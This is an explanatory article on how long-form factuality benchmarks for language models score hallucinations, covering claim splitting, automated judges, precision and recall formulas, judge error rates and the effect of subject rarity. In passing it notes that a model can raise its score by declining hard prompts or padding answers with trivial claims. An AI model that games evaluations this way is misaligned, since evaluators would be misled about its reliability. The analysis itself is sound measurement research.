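# Hallucination patterns in long answers: what factuality benchmarks show

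## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them as reference works, asking who somebody was, how a law came about or what a drug does. They get back several paragraphs, parts of which may be wrong. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. In work on long answers, the term covers both false factual claims and factual claims for which the checkers found no support, though an unsupported claim may still be true.

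A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a procedure for marking a model's replies. Short questions are easy to mark because the reply can be compared with a reference answer. Long-form factuality benchmarks use prompts that call for a biography, an encyclopedia entry or a detailed explanation, which have no single correct reply. Most of these benchmarks therefore use a program to split the reply into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. The program then looks for evidence on each claim and counts how many claims the evidence supports.

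### Why one verdict does not fit

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the version of the procedure that most later benchmarks copied, in *FACTSCORE*. They had ChatGPT and two other systems write biographies, and counted an average of 4.4 claims per ChatGPT sentence. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the claims but not others. Biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system. If each text had received a single true-or-false verdict, nearly every biography of this kind by a 2023 model would have been marked false, whether the model was good or bad.

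Some earlier researchers tried to get around this problem by adding a third label for partial support, but people tend to disagree about where partial support begins. Others accepted a text only if every part of it had support. Under that rule, a biography with two thirds of its claims right and one with a tenth right both score zero, so the score leaves out most of what a reader would want to know.

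Min and colleagues also count a claim as supported if a particular source that readers would trust backs it, rather than judging whether it is true independent of any source. This approach assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source backs a given claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions tolerably well, but an essay on the causes of a war would not. The second assumption is questionable even for biographies, since a wrong date of death lowers a model's score no more than a wrong hobby, but any other weighting would need someone to decide which claims matter more.

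### The procedure on an invented biography

Suppose Wikipedia has a page on Ilona Berzsek, a chemist invented for this example, and a model asked for her biography writes three sentences: *Ilona Berzsek was a Hungarian chemist born in Szeged in 1911. She studied in Vienna and won the Kossuth Prize in 1952. She played the violin and died in 1974.* A splitting program, usually a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, might turn these into eight claims.

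| Claim | On the Wikipedia page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Berzsek was Hungarian | Hungarian | supported |
| Berzsek was a chemist | chemist | supported |
| Berzsek was born in Szeged | Szeged | supported |
| Berzsek was born in 1911 | 1911 | supported |
| Berzsek studied in Vienna | doctorate from Vienna | supported |
| Berzsek won the Kossuth Prize in 1952 | Kossuth Prize, 1955 | refuted |
| Berzsek played the violin | no mention | unverifiable |
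| Berzsek died in 1974 | 1974 | supported |

The next step is to find evidence for checking each claim. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilt the FActScore program with openly available models, describes how the automatic version does this. The program searches a copy of Wikipedia using the subject's name and the claim together, and takes the five most relevant passages. It puts these before the claim, adds the question "True or False?", and gives the combined text to a second language model, the judge, whose reply becomes the verdict.

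When the only options are "supported" and "not supported", the claims about the prize and the violin both count as not supported, even though the page contradicts one and has no information about the other. Many benchmarks merge the two verdicts this way, so "unsupported" covers both refuted and unverifiable claims.

The last step is to calculate the percentage of claims that have support. Six of the eight claims in Berzsek's biography do, so it scores 75%. One of its three sentences would have passed if each sentence were marked as a unit, and the biography would have failed if it were marked as a whole.

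That 75% depends on how the splitter divides the text into claims. If it had split the prize into two claims, that she won it and that she won it in 1952, seven of nine claims would be supported, or 78%. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps an event together with its time and place, so a birth in Szeged in 1911 counts as one claim. Under that rule, the biography might yield six claims, four of them supported, and score 67%. On biographies, Song and colleagues' splitter produced about two claims per sentence, while Min and colleagues counted more than four, though the two sets of texts differed.

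Splitting an answer into very small claims also produces some that hardly anyone could get wrong. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) lists all 33 claims extracted from one paragraph about the University of Cambridge. Two of them state only that it is a university, and three more cover the single point that its colleges and buildings attract visitors. Such claims raise the score without informing the reader, so a score of 90% or 95% needs some discounting as a measure of how reliable the interesting parts are.

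### From verdicts to scores

Take an answer with *n* checked claims, of which the evidence supports *s*. Its factual precision is

P = s / n

and a model's score on the benchmark is the mean of P over all the prompts to which the model responded. The condition at the end is part of the definition. A reply along the lines of "I have no information about this person" contains nothing to check, so Min and colleagues leave it out of the mean, which allows a model to raise its score by declining the hard prompts.

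Annotators of the FActScore biographies could also label a claim irrelevant to the subject. The formula doesn't show how these claims are treated, but the published scores make sense only if they are counted in *n*. For PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it writes, 64.9% of the results were supported claims, 11.1% were unsupported and 14.8% were irrelevant, and most of the rest were refusals. Its published score of 71.5% is 64.9 divided by 90.7, the percentage of prompts that got a response. Without the irrelevant claims, the score would be about 85%. Many of those claims were search results that the system had copied in although they had little to do with the person, so there is a case for counting them against it, but they are not factual errors in the ordinary sense.

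Papers define "precision" differently. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) divide the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and refuted claims, leaving out claims the evidence does not settle. By that formula, Berzsek's biography has a precision of six out of seven, or 86%. Their tables also list a "true rate", the share of all claims that are supported (here six out of eight), which other researchers call precision, along with a false rate (one in eight) and an unverifiable rate (one in eight). Their precision is therefore not directly comparable with a FActScore figure.

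None of these ratios takes account of what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well and never gets to how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A full measure of recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, would need a list of everything that belongs in the answer, and for open questions no such list exists. The workaround in use since 2024 is to fix a number K of supported claims that counts as enough:

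R = s / K, or 1 if s is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if s is 0

The second line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Song and colleagues set K for each task to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. With K = 26, Berzsek's biography has a recall of 0.23 and an F1 of 0.35. With K = 11, its F1 would be 0.63. A rambling biography with 26 supported claims out of 40 has a lower precision, 65%, but with K = 26 its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.79. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs, and they leave open whether longer is better.

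The choice of K can matter more than the choice of model. F1 at K was first devised for the LongFact benchmark, where *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo's score as 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the same comparison, 92.8%, but its F1 at 64 was only 73.5. *FactAlign* (2024) used a K of 100 on LongFact prompts, and the median rule of Song and colleagues gave 32. F1 scores on LongFact from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same K, and even then the judge may differ.

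Zhao and colleagues use a stricter measure that scores the whole answer. They give an answer 1 if every claim in it is supported and 0 if any claim is unsupported or the model declines to answer, then take the mean. This answer-level score is close to what matters to a reader who wants to copy a paragraph without checking it.

Comparing a model's precision with its share of error-free answers shows whether its errors are concentrated in some answers. Zhao and colleagues compared five models on the 5,891 subjects that none of the five had declined to describe. On these subjects, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had a precision of 95.1%, and 39.7% of its answers contained no unsupported claims. Its answers contained about 27 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 4.9% chance of being unsupported, 26% of the answers (0.951 to the power of 27) would be error-free. The measured share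 is about one and a half times that, so the errors are concentrated in some answers. An answer of 27 claims contains 1.3 errors on average, and since only 60% of the answers have any, those must have about 2.2 each, compared with 1.8 if errors were scattered at random.

This calculation is rough, partly because the average of 27 claims comes from the full set of about 7,900 subjects and the other two figures come from the 5,891. Answers also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to be free of errors. If half of them had 17 claims and half had 37, random errors would leave 29% of answers clean rather than 26%. Overlapping claims also make errors bunch together. The Cambridge paragraph yielded one claim that the university has six schools and another that names the six, and a model that is wrong about the schools would probably fail both. This kind of bunching is less interesting than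 the kind that comes from a model being accurate on one subject and inaccurate on another.

The gap also appears in models besides GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both had 93.7% precision on the same subjects. If errors were independent, 24% of GPT-3.5's answers and 17% of Haiku's would be error-free, but the measured shares were 39.0% and 33.2%. Length probably explains part of the difference between the two models, since GPT-3.5 averaged 22 claims per answer and Haiku averaged 27.

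### Six benchmarks

Most of the evidence on where models go wrong comes from six sets of prompts, and their makers chose them for different reasons.

**FActScore** uses the names of 183 people from the database Wikidata, chosen to cover a range of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. All of them have a Wikipedia page. The prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Min and colleagues had a language model draft the list of claims in each biography, paid freelancers to correct the list, and paid other freelancers to check each claim against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on which system had written it. Any relevant claim that Wikipedia does not support counts as an error, including claims that Wikipedia doesn't address. Min and colleagues later added the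 automatic judge and a second list of 500 people, whose biographies only the judge has checked. Later papers that report a "FActScore" nearly always mean the automatic version.

**LongFact**, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, covers more than people. GPT-4 wrote its prompts, which span 38 topics and ask about both particular objects and concepts in each. According to *FactAlign*, every prompt also includes an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible, so that the answers are long. The benchmark's judge, SAFE, checks claims using Google. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, looks at the results and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim, and counts the claim as an error if they don't. SAFE reads only the snippets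 on the results page, not the pages themselves, so it suits encyclopedic facts better than details buried in a report.

Wikipedia's subjects are a poor sample of what people ask about, so **WildHallucinations** (Zhao and colleagues) takes its subjects from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. One language model picked out the proper nouns, and a stronger one confirmed them and removed ambiguous names. About 7,900 subjects remained, from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to software libraries, energy drinks and a driving school, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among their sources. The prompt asks the model being tested for a paragraph on what it knows about the subject. For evidence, the researchers searched Google for each name in advance and saved the readable pages among the top ten results, six on average. A claim counts as an error if the saved pages do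 not support it. The researchers dropped any subject with no usable page, so the benchmark leaves out the most obscure things people ask chatbots about.

**VeriScore** is mainly a scoring method, though it also includes a set of prompts. Song and colleagues objected that older methods split everything into claims, including opinions and figures of speech, and then penalise the model because no source confirms them. Examples from SAFE's splitter include "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore's splitter keeps only verifiable claims, roughly those that describe a single event or state in the real world, and uses neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The splitter found about three claims per hundred sentences in short stories and 231 per hundred in continuations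 of recent non-fiction books.

The main comparison covers 16 models on six tasks with 50 prompts each: biographies, LongFact prompts, everyday questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, history questions from AskHistorians, chatbot conversations that users had shared, and passages from books published in 2023 and 2024 for the model to continue. The judge gets snippets from up to ten Google results per claim. A claim passes only if the results support all its parts; otherwise it counts as an error. Song and colleagues first planned to separate contradicted claims from undecided ones, but dropped the distinction when their annotators found only 9 outright contradictions in 320 claims.

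By 2025 the strongest models made few errors on LongFact, around 1% of claims for OpenAI's GPT-5 family according to OpenAI's own report. **HalluHard** is intended to be harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in total, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. Citations can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the source is real but does not contain what the model attributes to it. Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper exists, but SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers do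 not change over time. To catch such errors, the judge opens the cited pages and PDFs and reads the relevant parts.

Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. The judge checks five randomly chosen claims per answer, so a model gains nothing by writing less. Fan and colleagues use this sampling in place of a recall score. For programming questions, the judge reads the whole answer, because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier. It fails the answer if it finds even one non-existent package, import or function call. Each model's headline average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one answer-level rate, so it is safer to read the four areas separately.

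In **LLMpedia**, the model largely chooses what to write about, whereas people or their programs choose what to ask in the previous five benchmarks. Saeed and Razniewski start each of their large runs with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and have a model write an encyclopedia article about him with links to related subjects. After a filter removes duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", the model writes articles on the linked subjects, then on the subjects linked from those, and so on. It works closed-book, using what it learned in training and no web search. The runs produced about 1.3 million articles, roughly a million by GPT-5-mini and the rest by Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

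There are too many claims to check them all, so checkers sample up to ten per article. The public audit described in the companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) covers 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. The evidence is the subject's Wikipedia page or, for subjects without one, pages from a graded list of 133 reputable websites. The judge labels each claim as supported, refuted or having insufficient evidence, and is instructed not to call a claim refuted merely because the evidence does not mention it. The search for evidence uses only the subject's name, so that a false claim in the article cannot lead it to pages that repeat the claim. However, a true claim that appears only on pages about something else is likely to be labelled as having insufficient evidence.

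## Unsupported claims and false claims

Most of these benchmarks count refuted and unverifiable claims together, so their error rates can be far from the percentage of claims that are false. An answer can also mislead even if every claim in it has support.

### Four different cases

The simplest case is the Kossuth Prize in Ilona Berzsek's invented biography. The date in the model's answer is 1952, but she won the prize in 1955, so the claim is false.

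A benchmark can count a true claim as an error if it checks the claim against the wrong source. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but Flaherty's own page doesn't mention it, so FActScore's program counted the claim as an error.

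Other claims are too vague to check. One in the VeriScore study was that the journal *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* published a systematic review of sex differences in 2019, which is not enough to identify the review. The splitter sometimes causes the vagueness. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is clear enough inside a paragraph, but a judge that sees only that sentence cannot tell which film it means. Splitters can also garble a claim. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that VeriScore had turned a sentence about unpredictable rainforest weather into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore then marked this claim as unsupported, although the model had never made it.

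Counting unsupported claims misses some errors. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer and a football coach. The model gave the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the coach's death in 1970 as if they belonged to one person. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

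Chiang and Lee's alternative measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Annotators scored 300 paragraphs both ways, 100 from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
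| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama does better than Tulu, another open model, on the first measure but worse on the second. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages it was given, while Tulu copied less and was better at distinguishing between people.

These gaps are probably close to a worst case. Chiang and Lee chose names shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and they gave each model five retrieved passages that could come from several of those people's pages. WildHallucinations removed ambiguous names from its list, so merged identities should affect its results much less.

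D-FActScore does not catch every bad combination of true claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that presents the height of Mount Fuji as the reason for Tokyo's population. Both halves are true, so splitting them into separate claims removes the false causal link and leaves only true claims to check. VeriScore's splitter tends to keep such links inside the claim, but the judge then needs evidence for the link as well as for both halves, and often there is none.

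### How many unsupported claims are false

The best-known figures on this come from Song and colleagues, who gave three annotators 320 claims from model answers on a range of tasks, with up to ten Google results for each claim. All three annotators labelled the same 50 claims and agreed completely on 82% of them. They divided the other 270 among themselves.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
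| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, part of the claim not settled | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, results point both ways | 7 | 2.2% |

Song and colleagues merged the last three rows into "unsupported" partly because there were few contradictions. The language models they tried as judges also did worse with three verdicts to choose from than with two.

Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims, about 6%, were demonstrably false. The error rate in this sample could be from 2.8% to 45%, depending on how many of the inconclusive claims are true. Song and colleagues later looked at 40 unsupported claims from GPT-4o's answers and found nothing that directly contradicted any of them. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. Settling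 a claim like that takes a specialist or a long search, rather than search snippets alone.

LLMpedia's 2026 figures look similar. In a random sample of subjects, evidence supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims and refuted 1.2%, leaving 30.5% unverifiable. Vagueness probably explains little of that 30.5%, because LLMpedia's extraction prompt has the splitter skip vague and hedged statements. Missing evidence explains more. For the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and did not settle the other six. A wider set of websites supported five of those six.

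The *LLMPEDIA* demonstration paper is inconsistent about what the unverifiable claims are. Its abstract leaves open whether they are obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination, which seems right. Later, it attributes the growth in unverifiable claims on more remote subjects to evidence that doesn't cover what the model knows, but the data do not show this. Sources are unlikely to contradict an invented detail about a little-known society, because little has been written about it. The rate of false claims could therefore be much higher than the refuted rate of 1.2%, especially where sources are scarce.

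For WildHallucinations, Zhao and colleagues picked 50 subjects at random and reviewed by hand every claim that their judge had marked unsupported in the answers of three models. The flagged claim was not a model error in 19.4% of cases for GPT-4o, 25.9% for Claude 3 Haiku and 26.7% for Llama-3-70B. In some of these cases the program had failed to retrieve the relevant passage, and in others the judge had misread it. The percentages fit counts as low as 7 of 36 claims for GPT-4o and 12 of 45 for Llama, so the samples may have been small and the differences between models could be due to chance.

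In Zhao and colleagues' audit, about three quarters of flagged claims were model errors, whereas Song and colleagues found contradictions for only 6%. The texts differ, and a paragraph about a product or a person is easier to check than an explanation of a historical trend, but the difference in criteria probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues were looking for mistakes introduced by the checking process, and a claim that nothing confirms or contradicts doesn't count as one. Some of the claims they classed as model errors may therefore be unverifiable rather than false. The audit also left out the claims that had passed, so it cannot show how many errors the judge missed.

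The results were less clear for models that search the web. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 flagged claims from two such models, Command R and Command R+. In 52 cases the model had found the right page but departed from it. In 33 the judge was wrong, for example when it rejected a camera screen's "4.2 million dots" although the evidence gave the figure as 4,200,000. In another 21, web pages contradicted each other, as when one listed a Microsoft researcher as deputy managing director and another listed her as assistant managing director. Rajendhran and colleagues also found that verdicts flip when a search returns both pages that support a claim and pages that contradict it.

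### How well judges agree with people

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three judges on 786 claims from 18 biographies. Three students with full use of the internet labelled each claim, and the majority label was taken as correct. FActScore's judge matched the majority label on 70.0% of claims, SAFE on 84.5%, and the researchers' own judge, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE checks a claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search if the page does not support it.

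FActScore's figure is low mostly because of the evidence the judge uses. A biography mentions films, employers, towns and relatives, and details about them are often on their own pages rather than the subject's. The judge may therefore reject a true claim even when it reads the page correctly. In a sense, the judge and the students applied different standards, because FActScore tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the students checked whether any reliable source did. The 70% figure is a reason not to read a FActScore as a truth rate, but it doesn't show that the judge is bad at its own task.

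SAFE, which reads only search snippets, rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but no single snippet did. SAFE also rejected the claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, because five searches kept returning a line that ran the film's 50 nominations for all awards together with the words "Academy Awards". BAFE correctly accepted both claims with less searching, and cost about 7 cents per answer compared with 49 cents for SAFE.

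Agreement rates like these depend on the share of claims that are true. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a judge that marks every claim as true will agree with people 90% of the time and catch no errors.

Checking citations is harder. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. They then compared three automatic judges with the labels on which the two people agreed:

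| Comparison | Does the cited source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Full text helps in the second column. SAFE rejected a claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the snippets showed only that the cited article was a general review. HalluHard's judge opened the article and found the supporting passage. Missing context like this explained half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the two judges differed in how closely a claim had to match the source's wording, which was also the two people's main disagreement. The lead over the OpenAI model is only about four claims in a sample this size.

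HalluHard's judge wrongly fails some claims and wrongly passes others. It failed a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human reviewer agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% of its verdicts on content. In one of those disagreements, the judge had passed a claim that attributed a general rule about puns in trademarks to a court opinion, but the reviewer said the opinion never states such a rule.

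Several studies from 2026 show how much the direction of error varies:

- *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of AI-generated search rankings, tested three judges that mostly erred by letting fabricated claims through. The best caught 82% of the claims it should have penalised and the worst caught 27%.
- *NewsBench* (2026), which covers AI news reporting, found the opposite tendency: its judge was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. But when fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true, they found that 60% were correctly flagged or at least debatable. Some apparent judge errors are evidently human ones.
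- In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges received 300 claims with an added falsehood on which the reference text was silent. It accepted 42 of them, along with all 300 unaltered claims.

Separate verdicts for refuted and unverifiable claims only help if the judge can tell the two apart. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a small judge model on 300 claims, giving it passages written for other claims instead of the relevant evidence. The judge should have left all 300 undecided, but it decided 43 and called 32 of those refuted. LLMpedia's judge cannot be wrongly refuting claims nearly as often, since it refuted only 1.2% of claims in total. A possible safeguard is the rule in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) that a program accepts a "refuted" verdict only if the judge has also rated at least one passage as contradicting the claim, with a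 confidence of 0.6 or more.

### What judge errors do to a measured rate

Suppose that a share *e* of a model's claims is false. The judge misses a share *m* of the false claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones, whether it misread the evidence or never found it. The error rate that the benchmark reports will then be, on average,

measured rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the same relation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, writing it in terms of accuracy instead of error.

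With *m* at 10% and *f* at 2%, which would be a good judge by the standards above, the formula gives these results:

| True error rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged claims that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 5% |

When the true error rate is 30%, the judge's mistakes have little effect on the result. When it is 1%, the benchmark reports nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged claims are flagged wrongly. If *m* is the share of bad claims the judge misses and *f* is the share of good claims it flags, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of *f* / (*m* + *f*), here 16.7%. The benchmark overstates error rates below that point and understates those above it.

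This makes it hard to compare models with true error rates near 1%. If one model has a true error rate of 0.5% and another has 1%, their measured rates would be 2.4% and 2.9%, so half the error rate looks like a minor improvement. The absolute gap stays fairly accurate because the false alarms nearly cancel when one measured rate is subtracted from the other, but only if *f* is the same for both models. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the better model's true claims and 2% of the other's, the better model's measured rate rises to 3.4% and it appears to be the worse one.

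A difference of that size is plausible. Combining the WildHallucinations audit with the models' overall scores, and ignoring missed errors, gives an *f* of roughly 1.6% for GPT-4o, 1.8% for Claude 3 Haiku and 3.8% for Llama-3-70B. Part of that spread may be chance, but a model that writes about less documented details would probably set off more false alarms. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements between models may come from judge error.

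If *m* and *f* are known, the formula can be turned around:

e = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Researchers have to estimate *m* and *f* by having people label a sample of claims. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when the judge is weak, the denominator is small and the corrected figure becomes unstable. Reusing one set of estimates for several models also assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. If the measured rate is lower than the estimate of *f*, the corrected error rate is negative, a problem that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests.

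People would have to check about 3,000 true claims to estimate an *f* of 2% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. The BAFE study had 786 claims in total, which would give a margin of error of about one point even if all of them had been true. The checkers would also need to be right more than 99% of the time, but the two HalluHard annotators disagreed on 7.5% of content verdicts.

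A very low measured rate shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed. OpenAI reports around 1% for GPT-5 on LongFact, so the judge's *f* on those answers cannot be much above 1%, or false alarms alone would have produced a higher figure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of automated customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of error, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge is little evidence of the true rate. A judge that missed four errors in five and raised no false alarms would report 1% for a model with a true rate of 5%.

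This problem affects benchmarks with high error rates much less. Even if every disagreement over content in the HalluHard study were a false alarm, making *f* about 12%, a measured error rate of 30% would still mean a true rate of at least 20%.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial claims, like those in the Cambridge paragraph, raise a model's factual precision. If a share *t* of its claims is so obvious that the model always gets them right, and it is right on a share *p* of the others, its factual precision is *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*. A model that is wrong on 10% of its informative claims has an error rate of 10% if it makes no trivial claims, and 7% if 30% of its claims are trivial.

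Padding can also change a ranking. Suppose one model makes errors in 10% of its informative claims and writes no trivial ones, while another makes errors in 12% of its informative claims, but a quarter of all its claims are trivial and true. The second model's overall error rate is 9%, so it ranks higher.

Repetition has a less predictable effect on scores, because repeated errors also count more than once. It probably raises scores on balance, since the facts that models repeat tend to be basic ones, such as a person's profession or a building's location. Splitters also add repetition. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's splitter had produced four claims about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a judge accepted the first two and rejected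 the others, the passage would score 50%, even though the rejected praise was its only information beyond a basic definition.

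## Rare subjects

The best-known result from these benchmarks is that language models are less accurate about subjects on which people have written little. More exactly, when a model answers closed-book, its factual precision (the share of its claims that have support) is lower for subjects with less text in its training data. Precision covers only the answers a model gives, so a model that declined every obscure subject would not show the pattern. It also measures support rather than truth, which matters a great deal here because a subject with little text in the training data usually has little text for a judge to check claims against.

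### How benchmarks estimate rarity

The direct way to measure rarity is to count how often a subject appears in the model's training text, which is possible only for the few models whose developers publish that text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, combining variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." Even among countries, a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less.

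Counting how often a subject is mentioned is hard because a program has to work out whom or what each mention refers to. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used software that links phrases to Wikipedia entries. It counted mentions of a subject separately from mentions of a particular form of its name, since a person can be famous under one name and hardly known under another. It also dropped every count of zero, because the software may have missed the mentions. That is sensible, but it removes some of the rarest cases.

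The developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so benchmarks use stand-ins for how often a subject appears in it. For FActScore, Min and colleagues took the larger of two numbers, the mentions of a person in Wikipedia and the views of that person's page, because either number alone could be too low if the linking software failed or a page title did not match. They sorted people into five groups, from under 100 to 100,000 or more. They describe the groups as levels of frequency in the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI could have counted that for ChatGPT.

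Stand-ins for how rare a subject is can be poor. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted how often the subjects in a large extract from Wikidata appear in that database and in Dolma, an open collection of training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two counts had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias and found a correlation of about 0.6 for rivers and for car models, but 0.16 for natural disasters.

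WildHallucinations uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Suppose the text has *n* tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gives each one a probability *p* after reading the tokens before it. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to compute the perplexity of each subject's name by itself, assuming that models predict familiar names more easily. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. *TailNLG* (2026) gives some support to this assumption, because subjects with few Wikidata entries had higher perplexity than well-documented ones across the models it tested. But perplexity also depends on the wording of a name, so an unknown man called John Smith would have a low score, and a popular software library with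 a made-up name could have a high one.

Zhao and colleagues also split their subjects by whether they had a Wikipedia page. This is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of rarity. Wikipedia covers science and history better than new or specialised subjects, so a recent product with hundreds of web pages about it can count as rare.

LLMpedia measures a subject's rarity by the number of links between its article and the starting article on Vannevar Bush. This partly reflects closeness to Bush, an American engineer, so a famous footballer may be further from him than an obscure colleague of his. The distance also varies by model. GPT-5-mini reached the Association for Computational Linguistics after four links and Llama after three. On average, though, more distant subjects are rarer. All ten subjects sampled at one link from Bush had a Wikipedia page, compared with 51% of those at six links.

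### When researchers choose the subjects

In FActScore, ChatGPT's precision was 80% on the most common people and 16% on the rarest. Min and colleagues spread their 183 people evenly over five levels of fame, so each figure rests on about 37 people, or fewer after excluding refusals. The gap is still far too wide to be due to chance. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, showed the same decline, and so did PerplexityAI, although it searches the web.

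Gaps in Wikipedia explain a little of the decline. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare and very rare people and searched the whole web for evidence. They found it for three, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which is on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, ChatGPT's precision on them would be about 24% instead of 16%. Thirty claims is a small sample, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for three in 30, about 27%, would raise precision only to 38%. Some of the other 27 claims may be true but undocumented, though a model trained on text would have had few ways to learn them.

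*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of how to keep models from reproducing copyrighted text, tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on FActScore's rarity groups. Precision on rare and very rare people again levelled off well below precision on frequent ones. Rarity made little difference for a much smaller model in the same study, which had low precision in every group because it had learned little even about famous people.

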